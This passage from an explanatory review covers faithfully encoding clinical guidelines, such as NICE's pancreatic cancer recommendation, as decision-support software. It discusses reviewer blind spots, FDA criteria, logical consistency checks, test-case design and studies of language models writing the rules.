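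The article's summary table also contains faults that survived the meetings. One criterion concerns two kinds of blood pressure drug, ACE inhibitors and sartans, and warns against combining two of either kind or one of each. Its printed translation has this structure:

```
older adult AND (2 or more ACE inhibitors)
            OR (2 or more sartans)
            OR (ACE inhibitor AND sartan)
```

The alternatives have no brackets around them, so the age condition would apply only to the first one, as in the unbracketed pancreatic rule. Software using this line would warn about a 40-year-old who takes an ACE inhibitor and a sartan. The omission is probably a mistake, because two similar criteria later in the same table have the brackets in the right place. Clinicians could easily have overlooked it because they already knew that the list is for older people.

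Other entries in the table changed the meaning slightly. "Major depression" without treatment became "depression" without an antidepressant, which would prompt doctors to treat mild cases with drugs. The criterion on primary open-angle glaucoma, a disease of raised pressure in the eye, became a rule for patients "without eye drops". Taken literally, that rule would give no prompt for a patient who uses drops only for dry eyes. The project's detailed table adds drug codes, which may narrow "eye drops" to the right kind, but a reviewer who saw only the summary could not tell whether they do.

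### Three clinicians and a language model's rules

Experts had spent months on these projects' rules before reviewers judged them. Gupta and colleagues instead had clinicians judge rules that a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written from NICE's guidance on pancreatic and lung cancer. The model listed the medical terms in the text, then the relations between them, and then wrote the rules in answer set programming, producing 40 for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. The researchers gave it six worked examples, all from the pancreatic guidance, and used the same ones for lung cancer to see whether the method would also work there.

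Three clinicians judged every rule independently after an introduction to the notation. For each one they saw the guideline statement, the code and a plain-language rendering, and then chose one of five categories:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No translation | The statement produced no rule |
| Correct | The rule matches the statement completely |
| Incorrect | The rule is medically or logically wrong |
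| Missing key information | The rule is incomplete but would still work clinically |
| Hallucinated content | The rule contains something the statement doesn't |

On average, the clinicians judged 54.8% of the lung cancer translations correct. They judged a larger share of the pancreatic rules correct, as expected, since the examples came from that guidance. Agreement between the reviewers, measured by kappa (which corrects for chance agreement), was 0.716 for each guideline. Gupta and colleagues call this range moderate to high, but reviewers given the same three texts still sometimes put the same rule in different categories.

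The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which the model wrote the rules in a single step from the same examples. It scored 58.2% on lung cancer, with a kappa of 0.857. With three reviewers, the 3.4-point difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25). The stepwise method left fewer statements without a rule, which Gupta and colleagues consider an advantage because a reviewer can correct a flawed rule more easily than notice a missing one. Neither method involves training the model, so a newer model could replace it and would probably raise the share of correct rules.

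Most of the faulty rules had lost a detail. The model dropped the word "urgent" from some recommendations, or left out that surveillance was for pancreatic cancer. Invented content was rare. The reviewers found one case in the pancreatic rules, where the model had replaced an ordinary CT with the specialised "pancreatic protocol CT". Some statements rightly produced no rule, such as the one that every cancer alliance (a regional NHS partnership) should have a system for rapid access to a type of scan.

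The category "missing key information" is lenient, because the incomplete rules in it still count as clinically effective. If a rule advises a CT scan but omits "urgent", the patient may get the right test two months late. By the definition of a faithful encoding, that rule is wrong for every patient it covers, so developers who reuse these categories should ask reviewers to judge separately how much harm each omission could do.

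Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic rules on the oncologists' twenty patient descriptions and compared the results with answers that clinicians had validated. The model also turned each description into facts that the rules could use. Added up over the twenty patients, the answers contained 77 recommendations. The software produced 66, of which 59 were right, so it missed 18 and added 7. Precision, the share of its output that was right, was 59/66 = 0.894. Recall, the share of the expected recommendations that it found, was 59/77 = 0.766. The F1 score combines the two:

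F1 = (2 × 59) / (2 × 59 + 7 + 18) = 0.825

The misses were uneven. Recommendation 1.1.5, on further tests when a scan leaves the diagnosis unclear, should have appeared for seven patients but appeared for none. Gupta and colleagues attribute most wrong outputs to the patient facts, and their prompts show how a fact and a rule could fail to match. In one worked example, the list of terms has "unclear diagnosis" while the rule looks for "diagnosis unclear". A program that compares text would not match these terms, even though they mean the same thing to a clinician. It is a guess that this mismatch caused the seven misses, though a failure every time points to something systematic.

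Four of the seven extra recommendations carry the label 1.2.5_B. This is probably the ultrasound half of the running example, for places without CT, since it appeared each time beside the CT recommendation. In the researchers' worked example, the ultrasound rule ends with the condition `not available("CT scan")`. A patient description would not normally include whether the local hospital has a scanner, so closed-world software would conclude that CT was unavailable and suggest both scans. A reviewer who compared the rule with the NICE text would find every element in place, because the fault appears only when the rule runs.

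The tests on the twenty patients activated about 64% of the rules, so the clinicians' reading was the only check on the rest.

### What reviewers miss

The opioid review, the French checklist and the cancer rules all contain faults that qualified reviewers read and approved. Omissions are the hardest faults to see, because a recommendation that the encoders forgot has no line in the rules document for a reviewer to approve or reject. Gupta and colleagues partly avoided this problem by starting from the guideline's statements and counting those without a rule. An encoding team can do the same by listing every statement in the guideline beside the rule that covers it, or why no rule does.

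Even then, the reviewer needs the full statement. Gupta and colleagues' illustration of the review gives the pancreatic recommendation up to the list of findings but leaves out the ultrasound fallback. If the reviewers saw only this version, a rule without the fallback would look complete.

Plain language can also hide an error. The worked example for the same recommendation tests for an age of more than 60, where NICE says "aged 60 and over", and it changes "weight loss" to "unexplained weight loss". The explanation beside it reads "over the age of 60", which few people would question in conversation. The model's own rule had the right age and did not add "unexplained". Showing the original sentence next to the rendering helps if the reviewer compares them word by word. A rendering could also state the result at the boundary, such as "a patient aged exactly 60: no advice", which a clinician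 is more likely to question.

Adding reviewers helps less when they share the same training. If three reviewers each had a 70% chance of noticing a given error, and their chances were independent, all three would miss it only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. But clinicians' shared training leads them to fill the same gaps in the same way. Everyone at the Lille meetings, for example, knew that the list was for older people. A reviewer with a different background, such as a programmer who asks what the unbracketed line does for a 40-year-old, would probably add more than another pharmacist.

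Guideline authors who find a gap tend to fill it. The opioid authors added the caution about combined tablets, and the French group added the exception for recent acute events. Both additions probably make the software safer. Whether they make it more faithful to the guideline depends on what the committee intended at the time, and an author who reviews the rules years later may be improving the guideline instead of remembering it. Three authors also can't speak for everyone who agreed to the text. An encoder can accept an addition openly by recording the author's name and the date in the decision log and sending the point to the guideline panel.

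### What the FDA expects clinicians to review for themselves

Doctors who use the software can also review it, and US regulation of the software depends partly on whether it is intended to let them do so. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a law of December 2016 excluded some decision support software from that category. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's current guidance, explains the four criteria that software must meet to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information, which can include clinical practice guidelines. It must support health professionals with recommendations, and it must be intended to let them independently review the basis for each one, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

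The third criterion favours the design that the opioid team chose for other reasons. The FDA accepts software that gives a clinician a list of options, ranked or unranked, as long as the software isn't meant to replace the clinician's judgement. Software that gives one specific instruction fails the criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

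FDA staff explained the fourth criterion to developers in a public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). They recommend that the software or its labelling describe the underlying sources in plain language, show the information that matters most for the decision first, and avoid overloading the reader. According to the National Law Review's account of the guidance, the clinician should also see the relevant facts about the patient and what remains unknown. Software that estimates the risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours fails this criterion, because an urgent decision leaves no time to check the reasoning. The same calculation without the 24-hour window can pass.

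Doctors can reasonably be asked to catch some errors when they see an alert. A GP who sees a pancreatic cancer alert with the patient's age, recorded weight loss, back pain and a link to the NICE text can notice that the weight loss came from a diet, or that the back pain is twenty years old. Outside reviewers could not, because they have not met the patient. The GP can also compare the alert with the NICE recommendation in about a minute.

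The GP is poorly placed to check the encoding as a whole. Suppose the rule fires only for patients over 60, but NICE also includes those who are exactly 60. Every patient who triggers the alert qualifies under NICE's wording, so a GP who checked every alert would find no errors, even though the alert never appears for patients who are exactly 60.

The FDA's staff define automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system, and they include failing to act because no prompt appeared. The GP can't correct that failure by reviewing the basis for a recommendation, because the software hasn't made one. A developer could have the software list the rules it checked and the condition that excluded each one, such as "age: not over 60". The GP could then question those conditions, but the screen would be longer for every patient.

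## Logical checks and test cases

Reviewers mostly read rules one at a time, and a GP who gets an alert sees only the rules that fired, so either can easily miss a patient whom no rule covers, or one who gets conflicting advice from two rules. A computer can find these gaps and conflicts by checking every combination of conditions.

### Checks that need no patients

Encoders often keep rules in a decision table, with a row for each rule and a column for each condition. The table below is an invented, faulty encoding of two NICE recommendations: referral for jaundice at age 40 or over, and a CT scan at age 60 or over for weight loss with at least one of the seven findings.

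| Row | Age | Jaundice | Weight loss with a listed finding | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 or over | Yes | Either | Refer |
| 2 | 60 or over | Yes | Yes | Refer, and consider CT |
| 3 | 60 or over | Either | Yes | Consider CT |
| 4 | 70 or over | No | Yes | Consider CT |
| 5 | Under 60 | No | Either | No advice |
| 6 | Under 40 | Yes | Either | No advice |

The cut-offs at 40, 60 and 70 divide patients into four age bands. Combined with two yes-or-no columns, these give 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, and a program can count the rows that match each one. Eleven combinations match exactly one row.

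Two cases match no row, which is a gap. They cover people aged 60 or over with neither jaundice nor the weight-loss combination. Neither NICE recommendation applies to these people, so a blank screen would be correct, but some programs stop with an error or use a default answer when no row matches.

Two other combinations each match rows 1, 2 and 3. A man of 65 with jaundice, weight loss and back pain gets three different answers, which is a contradiction if the table should give only one. If the software stops at the first match, he gets only the referral, and row 2 is unreachable because everyone it covers has already matched row 1. The encoder presumably wrote row 2 for these patients, and moving it to the top would make it reachable.

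The last combination, people aged 70 or over with the weight-loss combination and no jaundice, matches both rows 3 and 4, which give the same advice. This duplication is harmless unless somebody edits one row but not the other.

In a large table, a program can look for overlaps by comparing rows in pairs. Two rows can match the same patient unless their conditions in at least one column are incompatible. The table of 296 rules for patients with several long-term conditions has 296 × 295 / 2 = 43,660 pairs, which a computer can compare almost instantly. This check would find the blood pressure of 150/80 that fitted both the "high" and the "normal" branch. Finding gaps takes more computing, because the program has to search for a combination that no row covers. It will also report combinations that can't occur, such as male and pregnant, until somebody lists them as impossible.

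*A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* recommends looking for redundant and overlapping rules, missing conditions and actions, and conflicts. These checks find faults within the encoding, but they don't compare it with the guideline. If the guideline sets an age threshold of 60 and the encoder writes 65 in every row, the table can pass every check and still be wrong for patients aged 60 to 64.

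A contradiction check on SWRL rules can miss conflicting advice and does not detect gaps. If one rule concludes that a patient has the advice "refer" and another that the same patient has the advice "consider CT", a reasoner reports no contradiction, because nothing prevents a patient from having two pieces of advice. The encoder has to state that a patient can have only one, and that "refer" and "consider CT" are different. Even then, common reasoners apply SWRL rules only to individuals named in the data, so the contradiction appears only if the data include a patient who meets the conditions of both rules. Gaps don't appear because, under open-world reasoning, a patient without advice is treated as one whose advice is unknown.

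Even when a publication reports that its ontology is logically consistent, the rules may still conflict. Jing, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Ontologies Applied in Clinical Decision Support System Rules*, reviewed 81 publications and found that only about 20 mentioned any validation of the ontology. Some of the other teams may have validated their ontologies without reporting it.

### Proving a property of a diabetes guideline

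Formal verification goes further than looking for gaps and overlaps. Somebody writes the guideline as logical formulas, states a property it should have, and uses software to prove that the property follows. *Checking the Quality of Clinical Guidelines using Automated Reasoning Tools* (2008) applies this to a guideline on type 2 diabetes. The property was that blood glucose eventually goes down in every patient whose doctor follows the guideline. In outline, the proof has the form

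K ∧ G ⟹ eventually, glucose goes down

where G is the guideline's treatment steps and K is medical knowledge about what the treatments do in the body. The guideline alone isn't enough, because it tells the doctor which drug to give but doesn't describe the drug's effect in terms a program can use.

The proof succeeded even though patients who follow the guideline risk hypoglycaemia, in which blood glucose falls too low. The property requires glucose to fall but sets no lower limit, so treatment that lowers it too far still satisfies the property. The faults the method can find therefore depend on which properties people choose to state.

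The researchers used an automated theorem prover, which searches for proofs by itself, and KIV, an interactive program that needs a person to guide it. The automated prover immediately found a 25-step proof in one example, but KIV gave more elegant proofs. The researchers thought elegant proofs might help convince doctors that a guideline meets their quality requirements, though elegance matters less while a committee is still designing the guideline. They saw the gap between guideline developers and the formal knowledge that verification requires as one of the main remaining challenges.

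The diabetes proof is about the treatment the guideline recommends, whereas a faithful encoding must match that treatment whether it is good or bad. The proof also holds only for the formal version of the guideline. If the person who wrote G misread a sentence, the proof applies to a guideline that differs from the actual one.

An encoder can use the same idea on a small scale. The pancreatic rule should never give its advice to anyone under 60, and an additional finding should never make a patient lose the advice. A program can test both properties on all 512 combinations of the rule's nine conditions. The faulty version that requires exactly one finding fails the second test, because a patient with nausea would lose the advice if they also started vomiting.

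### Where the expected answer comes from

A test case consists of a description of a patient and an expected answer, which is the recommendation the software should give. The tester sets the expected answer before running the software, then compares it with the software's output.

Suppose a NICE guideline applies to patients aged 60 or over, but an encoder draws a flowchart that asks whether the patient is over 60. A tester working from the flowchart expects a patient of exactly 60 to get no advice. The software gives none, so the case passes despite the error. The test shows only that the code matches the flowchart, as in the Brazilian team's tests of its warfarin software.

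Generating tests automatically can make the problem worse. According to the study of rule authoring environments, it is feasible and desirable for software to generate every test case from a rule's logic and parameters, because writing test patients by hand takes so long. This works well for choosing the patients, but if the software also takes the expected answers from the rule, the rule will pass even if it doesn't match the guideline.

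To test whether the rules interpret the guideline correctly, the expected answers have to come from the guideline, preferably worked out by someone who hasn't seen the rules. *Automated Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations for Hereditary Cancer Risk* describes 192 test cases, at least one for each criterion in its guidelines, each based on the criterion's wording. Each case combined relatives' cancers, ages at diagnosis and disease features to trigger the criterion. Such cases can reveal a rule that fails to fire, but finding a rule that fires for too many patients also requires cases where the correct output is no advice.

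Another way to separate the expected answers from the rule is to write them first. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes tests that serve as the requirements before anyone builds the alert, as the acceptance test once it is finished, and as a check that later changes haven't broken it. The tester then can't copy the answers from the finished rule, though one person who writes both the tests and the rule may still misread the guideline the same way in both.

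The lack of expected answers also limits what exhaustive testing can achieve. A computer could run every patient profile in the French system for high blood pressure, but the guideline covered only about 13% of them. For the rest, only a specialist or the encoder could supply an expected answer.

### A test set for the pancreatic rule

The pancreatic rule's nine conditions have 512 combinations, too many for a clinician to answer by hand, but ten cases are enough to show the effect of each condition. For each condition, the set must include two patients who differ only in that condition and should get different answers. Engineers use this standard, called modified condition/decision coverage, to test aircraft software. It requires at least n + 1 cases for a rule with n independent conditions, while exhaustive testing requires 2ⁿ.

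| Case | Age | Weight loss | Findings | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | Yes | None | No advice |
| 2 | 72 | Yes | Diarrhoea | Consider CT |
| 3 | 72 | Yes | Back pain | Consider CT |
| 4 | 72 | Yes | Abdominal pain | Consider CT |
| 5 | 72 | Yes | Nausea | Consider CT |
| 6 | 72 | Yes | Vomiting | Consider CT |
| 7 | 72 | Yes | Constipation | Consider CT |
| 8 | 72 | Yes | New-onset diabetes | Consider CT |
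| 9 | 45 | Yes | Back pain | No advice |
| 10 | 72 | No | Nausea | No advice |
| 11 | 72 | Yes | Nausea and vomiting | Consider CT |
| 12 | 59 | Yes | Back pain | No advice |
| 13 | 60 | Yes | Back pain | Consider CT |

Case 1 differs from each of cases 2 to 8 in a single finding, so together they show that each of the seven findings affects the answer. Cases 3 and 9 differ only in age, and cases 5 and 10 only in weight loss. The answers apply only to this recommendation. In a test of the whole system, the patient in case 1 might get different advice, because NICE has a separate recommendation on unexplained weight loss.

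If the patients in cases 9 and 10 both had diarrhoea, the version of the rule without brackets would pass all ten cases, because it checks age and weight loss only for diarrhoea. With back pain in case 9 and nausea in case 10, it fails both, as it should. Using two different findings also means that at least one case still fails if an encoder lists the findings in another order, since only one finding can stand next to the last "and".

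The first ten cases would also not reveal a rule that wrongly requires exactly one finding, because none of their patients has two. Case 11 tests for this error. Cases 12 and 13 test the age cut-off. The patients in the first ten cases are 45 or 72, so software with any starting age from 46 to 72 would handle their ages correctly. For ages in whole years, testing 59 and 60 is enough to confirm the cut-off. If the software calculates age from the date of birth, the tester should use the day before the 60th birthday and the birthday itself.

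Ten cases picked at random from the 512 combinations would detect some errors much more often than others. The "exactly one" rule is wrong on 120 combinations, so ten random cases would include at least one of them about 93% of the time. A rule that leaves out constipation is wrong on only one combination, a patient of 60 or over with weight loss and constipation alone. Ten random cases would include that combination about 2% of the time, whereas case 7 always detects the error.

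The expected answers for all thirteen cases come from NICE's text. The text gives no answer for a patient who lost weight on a diet, or for a patient whose diabetes began thirteen months ago, so those answers come from the encoder's log of decisions. These two cases are still worth testing, but the tester should mark their answers as coming from the log, so that nobody mistakes a pass for agreement with NICE.

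### Passing one's own tests: the ASTI project

Lamy and colleagues tested ASTI, French software that critiques prescriptions, in three ways. Five guidelines became six sets of rules because the atrial fibrillation guideline covers two problems, the irregular rhythm and the risk of clots.

For the first test, the team wrote 202 patient profiles to cover the clinical situations in the guidelines and events such as poor tolerance of a drug. From each profile, they made one test case for each recommended treatment, which the software should accept, and five with randomly chosen treatments that the guideline doesn't recommend, which the software should criticise. They used the resulting 2,392 cases throughout development, and by the end the software passed every one.

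The second method examined the software's behaviour rather than its rules. The team chose a few values for each fact about the patient (such as 14, 18, 35 and 75 for age), generated nearly every combination, and ran the software on each one. It then gave the results to C4.5, a program that builds decision trees from examples, and turned off simplification so that the trees reproduced every result exactly. Each path through a tree describes a type of patient and ends in the treatments the software accepts for that patient. The designers compared the trees with the original guidelines.

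This exposed several errors. In the rules on lipid disorders, one recommendation was based on fibrates being less effective than statins, which is true for high cholesterol but not for other disorders, such as high triglycerides (another blood fat). The team limited the recommendation to high cholesterol. This kind of error is easy to miss when reading a rule alone, because the rule is right for the most common patients. The tree shows the advice beside each type of patient, which makes wrong advice easier to recognise. The method didn't work for high blood pressure because there were so many combinations that the tree would have been unreadable.

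For the third test, the team rephrased the rules in ordinary language and asked a physician to compare them with the guidelines. The physician's review led to eight changes:

| Set of rules | Patient profiles | Test cases, all passed | Decision tree | Changes after the physician's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 59 | 652 | No | 3 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 56 | 877 | Yes | 3 |
| Tobacco addiction | 31 | 348 | Yes | 0 |
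| Lipid disorders | 31 | 256 | Yes | 2 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 8 | 123 | Yes | 0 |
| Risk of clots | 17 | 136 | Yes | 0 |

One of the errors concerned the combination of a statin with fenofibrate, and another concerned the definition of high cardiovascular risk in people with diabetes. The rules on high blood pressure mishandled patients with diabetes and kidney failure who had no microalbuminuria. The diabetes rules needed a new rule to flag some weak two-drug combinations. The physician also noticed that some recommendations were missing, but the team had left these out on purpose. They included the advice against hypnosis for smokers, which the record system has no code for.

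The rules for diabetes and high blood pressure had the most test cases, yet they needed the most changes. This means that a perfect score is weak evidence that the team interpreted a guideline correctly. It doesn't mean that testing was useless, because larger guidelines have more places for an error. The team wrote both the rules and the expected answers, so a misreading could enter both. The software was also bound to get a perfect score eventually, because the team kept correcting it until it passed. The other two methods used something that the team's reading hadn't shaped, either the guideline's own text or a new reader.

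The test cases were useful later, when new evidence on glitazones, a group of diabetes drugs, required changes to two rules. The update took a few hours, mostly spent revising the test cases and rerunning them to check that nothing else had broken. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much who wrote the expected answers, because the tests only need to show whether the software's behaviour has changed where it shouldn't have.

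### When there are too many paths to check by hand

The number of tests can grow quickly, as it did with SAMI-L, the system for symptoms of lung cancer. Lobach and colleagues counted its decision nodes (the points where an algorithm can branch) and its pathways (the routes from the start to an end point).

| Algorithm | Decision nodes | Pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 29 | 19 |
| Depression | 42 | 39 |
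| Anxiety | 45 | 43 |
| Breathlessness | 87 | 113 |
| Pain | 1,425 | 3,194 |

The pain algorithm is so large because the numbers of possible answers to its questions multiply. One small part sorts patients by three levels of pain, six patterns of recent opioid use and two levels of kidney function, which gives 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 routes. The team wrote a program that followed one route to its end while listing the branches it hadn't taken, then returned to the latest of these and continued until none remained. For every route, the program produced a patient whose data matched it, including values at the boundaries. For example, a patient with a pain score of 8, only slow-release opioids and normal kidneys should get the advice to add a fast-acting opioid.

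Testing the algorithms separately took about 240 hours over nine months. The fatigue algorithm needed four rounds of testing and the pain algorithm five. The tests found programming errors, irregularities in the conversion of opioid doses, and flowchart wording too unclear to program. They also found faults in the clinical logic, such as advice to raise the dose of a drug for depression while keeping it the same for anxiety. Two algorithms can conflict like this even if each is reasonable on its own, so testing every pathway in each one can miss the conflict. Anxiety and depression alone have up to 43 × 39 = 1,677 pairs of pathways.

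The researchers then sent ten complete cases through the whole system, from the clinic's computer to the printed report. This took another 40 hours and twelve rounds. Most of the errors came from the way the clinic's software submitted data, such as a date in a format the rules couldn't read, so testing the pathways alone could not have found them.

Lobach and colleagues required 100% accuracy before release, measured against flowcharts that a clinical expert had approved. The expert also reviewed the recommendations, so the answers did not depend only on the encoder's reading of the guidelines. However, the panels that had turned the guidelines into flowcharts had stopped meeting by the time programming began, and only two clinical experts were available for questions. If a flowchart departed from the guideline, the error could have passed every round of checks.

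Most teams can't test every pathway, so they have to select test cases. Tso, Yuen and colleagues (2016), in *Test Case Selection in Pre-Deployment Testing of Complex Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied how to do this for ATHENA-HTN, the blood pressure version of the ATHENA system, after encoding an updated guideline. The encoding had 26 decision points and 3,120 possible combinations of output. The team mapped the logic and chose 100 cases, which tested all of the major pathways but only 1% of the combinations, or about 31. Many of the 100 cases must therefore have produced the same output as another.

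Whether 1% is too little depends on how the pieces of advice interact. If the software decides about a diuretic and a follow-up visit independently, testing each once is enough. If one piece of advice should suppress the other, the tester needs a patient who qualifies for both. A count of combinations does not distinguish these two situations, and neither does a count of the rules that fired, such as the 64% that the twenty pancreatic cancer patients activated. A rule that fires for one typical patient may still be wrong at its cut-off or in its exception.

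Tests can also measure something other than whether the advice is right. *Development and evaluation of the COntextualised and Personalised Physical activity and Exercise* (Braun, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes the COPPER ontology, which helps inactive Belgian adults plan physical activity. COPPER doesn't encode a clinical guideline, but it uses SWRL, and the team documented its tests in unusual detail. One researcher wrote the rules, trying each on an example as soon as it was finished, and two colleagues reviewed them. The Pellet reasoner found no contradictions.

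The team then wrote 22 competency questions, each naming something the ontology must be able to take into account, such as a person's fitness. COPPER fully met 12 of them, partly met 4 and didn't yet meet 6, mainly because those need probabilities or sensor data. Meeting a question shows only that a relevant rule exists, not that the rule is correct.

The researchers tested COPPER's recommendations with five invented users. One, Petra, is 44, has an average household income and a dog, and prefers short activities that she can do alone. COPPER suggested 22 activities for her and, once she had chosen a walk in the park, 40 possible obstacles. The researchers judged these results by working out what the rules should allow. The rules on income and fitness did not restrict her, so the results would have been the same if the encoder had left both rules out. A second user who differed from Petra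 only in fitness would show whether the fitness rule works, as with the paired cases for the pancreatic rule.

### Testing inside the record system

Correct logic can still fail once it runs on real records. Shenvi, Boxwala and colleagues (2026), in *A Standards‐Based, Cloud‐Hosted CDS System for Gonorrhea Treatment and HIV Screening*, tested their software in four stages because each setting let them test something the others didn't. The software warns emergency doctors who order the wrong drug or dose for gonorrhoea and suggests an HIV test when one is due. It runs on a central server that hospitals' record systems contact over the internet.

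| Stage | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Logic alone | Whether the rules run and follow their specification | Any transfer of data |
| Developers' own test server | The whole service together | The hospital's own data formats, which may differ |
| Test copy of the hospital's record system | Connection, speed and ease of use | Staff have to create patients by hand, so nobody can automate it |
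| Live record system | Real patients' data | Hospital policy forbids invented patients, so testers can't choose the cases |

For the third stage, the team wrote 31 cases that tested every component of the logic at least once. The cases varied in allergies, body weight, age, sex, earlier test results and earlier prescriptions. Some checked that the software gave no recommendation when it shouldn't, such as for a patient under 13. Others used weights below and above 150 kg, where the recommended dose changes. These show that the rule uses weight, but only a case at exactly 150 kg can show which dose applies at the boundary. The pancreatic rule likewise needs a case with a patient aged exactly 60.

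The problems at this stage were with network security, the hospital's data coding, speed, and the record system's partial support for the standard that connects it to the server. The team had also needed to adapt the logic to the way the record system codes certain injectable drugs, a mismatch that testing the logic alone would not reveal.

The software first ran in silent mode in the live system for several weeks, generating warnings for real patients that no doctor saw. The team examined when warnings appeared, which led to further changes in the hospital's settings. In the three-month pilot that followed, with 19 clinicians, doctors' actions triggered the software 522 times, and it returned advice 33 times. Checking those 33 can reveal false alerts, but finding missed alerts would require reviewing a sample of the 489 times it returned no advice. Silent mode is a good time for this kind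 of review because no doctor is relying on the software yet.

### Rules that language models write

By 2026, language models could turn guidelines into large numbers of executable rules, which leaves people less time to check each one. It therefore matters more what each automatic check compares the rules with.

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, compared language models with a rule engine, a program that executes fixed rules. Each had to choose which of nine lung cancer treatment scenarios applied to a patient, given the same patient facts and cancer stage. The rule engine's choice matched the clinician's plan for 79.9% of patients. The best language model set-up, which included the guideline's entry conditions word for word, reached 59.5%. Also asking the model to reason step by step gave 58.3%, and adding nine worked examples lowered the result to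 35.4%.

The models in the study had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the gap may not hold for the much stronger models available by late 2026. Whatever the model's size, the rule engine has the advantage of always giving the same answer to the same facts, so a tester can run through its pathways once and rely on the result.

Two AI coding assistants, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the rules. For the lung cancer task, they worked from American and Chinese guidelines, and the researchers compared the rules with those documents. For two other sets of test questions, the rules came from decision trees drawn by the questions' creators. Comparing rules with such a tree can't reveal where the tree departs from its guideline. On one of these sets, the rule engine reached the reference conclusion 96.3% of the time, against 83.7% for the best alternative using the same language model. Much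 of that lead is expected because the rules and the reference answers follow the same trees. Lu and colleagues write that their checks are not independent clinical validation.

Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, converted guidelines on a far larger scale, to produce training questions for a medical language model. From 841 documents, GPT-5.4 extracted 3,796 usable recommendations and turned each into a decision tree. The model then checked whether every tree was complete and clear and whether the guideline supported its variables, and 2,800 passed. A converter turned these into functions in the Python programming language, and 2,793 passed a final check that they ran and agreed with their trees. The checks in the two projects compare the rules with quite different things:

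| Check | Rules compared with |
|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues: researchers compare lung cancer rules with the published guidelines | Source text |
| Lu and colleagues: researchers compare the other rules with ready-made decision trees | Another version of the rules |
| Shen and colleagues: language model checks that the guideline supports each variable | Source text |
| Shen and colleagues: program compares each function with its decision tree | Another version of the rules |
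| Shen and colleagues: program reruns all 9,991 stored questions | The same rules' earlier answers |
| Shen and colleagues: researchers read individual rules beside their guidelines | Source text |

The rerun reproduced every stored answer, which shows that the functions are stable but not that they match their guidelines. Only the comparisons with the source could find a misinterpretation, and the same language model that had drawn the trees made the only comparison that covered the whole collection. A model that misinterprets a sentence while writing a rule may well make the same mistake while checking it.

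When the researchers read a rule on collecting urine from children, they found that the function mishandled an exception. The guideline calls for a catheter if the child can't reliably give a clean sample in the ordinary way, but the function could recommend both methods at once because it didn't give the exception priority over the general rule. Correcting the error changed an answer in four of the six questions about how the advice would change with the patient's condition, and in neither of the two questions about a fixed patient. The faulty function had passed the model's check, the comparison with its tree and the rerun.

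## Comparison with clinicians' decisions

Working out an expected answer from the guideline for every test case takes time, so many teams do a quicker check by counting how often the software and clinicians agree on the same patients. How to interpret the agreement rate depends on the clinicians' task, and published rates come from three different tasks.

| Clinician's task | What agreement suggests | What disagreement may mean |
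|---|---|---|
| Apply the guideline to each case | The clinician and the encoder read the guideline alike | An encoding error, a slip by the clinician, or unclear wording |
| Decide as in ordinary practice | The advice resembles what clinicians would do | Any of these, or a good reason to depart from the guideline |
| None, because the team looks up what doctors did in the past | The advice resembles past care | Any of these, or an older guideline, or facts that never reached the record |

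Software can follow a guideline correctly and still disagree with clinicians' decisions. For example, a GP who applies NICE's pancreatic cancer recommendation to a 63-year-old man with weight loss and constipation will answer "consider an urgent CT scan". A GP using ordinary judgement may learn that he has just started a drug that causes constipation, and decide to see him again in two weeks. If the team checking the software takes his case from 2012 records, it may find only a prescription for a laxative, because NICE didn't publish the recommendation until 2015. Software that suggests the scan would match only the first of these decisions.

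An encoding is faithful if the software gives the advice the guideline intends, and only the first task tests this directly. The other tasks are better at predicting how doctors will receive the software. For example, Lu and colleagues' rule engine matched the clinician's plan for 79.9% of lung cancer patients. The mismatches could include encoding errors, but also cases where the patient was too frail for the standard treatment or didn't want it.

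### Nineteen differences in the ATHENA hypertension test

Martins, Lai and colleagues (2006), in *Offline Testing of the ATHENA Hypertension Decision Support System Knowledge Base*, used the first task. A physician reviewed 100 test cases and recommended drugs for each, working from the guidelines and from a rules document that described the encoded knowledge. The team then compared these recommendations with those of the software, ATHENA-HTN, and found 19 differences:

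| Explanation | Differences | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| The software's recommendations were more complete | 15 | The physician's answer |
| Ambiguous wording in the rules document misled the physician | 3 | The rules document |
| The rules document contained something that nobody had encoded | 1 | The software |

The team traced only one of the 19 differences to a missing rule, so counting every difference as a software error would have overstated the number of errors. Software checks every drug class for every patient, whereas a physician on the eightieth case may write down the obvious drug and move on. Finding the three ambiguities was also useful, because clinicians who approve an ambiguous rules document may be approving a different rule from the one in the code.

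A team therefore has to explain each difference before deciding what to change. *A Mobile App for Hypertension Management Based on Clinical Practice Guidelines* describes a less careful procedure. The developers gave three nurses with doctorates the reference rules and seven scenarios that together covered every possible judgement at the decision points. The nurses wrote their recommendations in free text, and where these differed from the app's, the developers used the nurses' opinions to improve the app. If the ATHENA team had deferred to its physician in the same way, it could have removed 15 recommendations that the guideline supported.

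Reviewers can also err in the software's favour. The people who sort the differences have often built the software, and they may call its advice "more complete" when a sensible doctor would leave that advice out. Each of the 15 needs a sentence in the guideline to support it. For their opioid system, Trafton and colleagues sent plain errors, such as a miscoded diagnosis, straight to the person who maintained the rules. The expert reviewers discussed differences about clinical advice among themselves before anyone changed the software.

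The hypertension test also revealed three new boundaries, or limits to what the software could handle, and led to three updates to the encoded knowledge. The test could miss errors in cases where the physician and the software agreed, because both relied on the rules document. If the document contained a misreading of the guideline, a physician who trusted it would have made the same mistake as the software. A physician who has only the guideline can reveal such a misreading, but vague wording will then cause more differences. A team with two physicians could give the rules document to just one of them.

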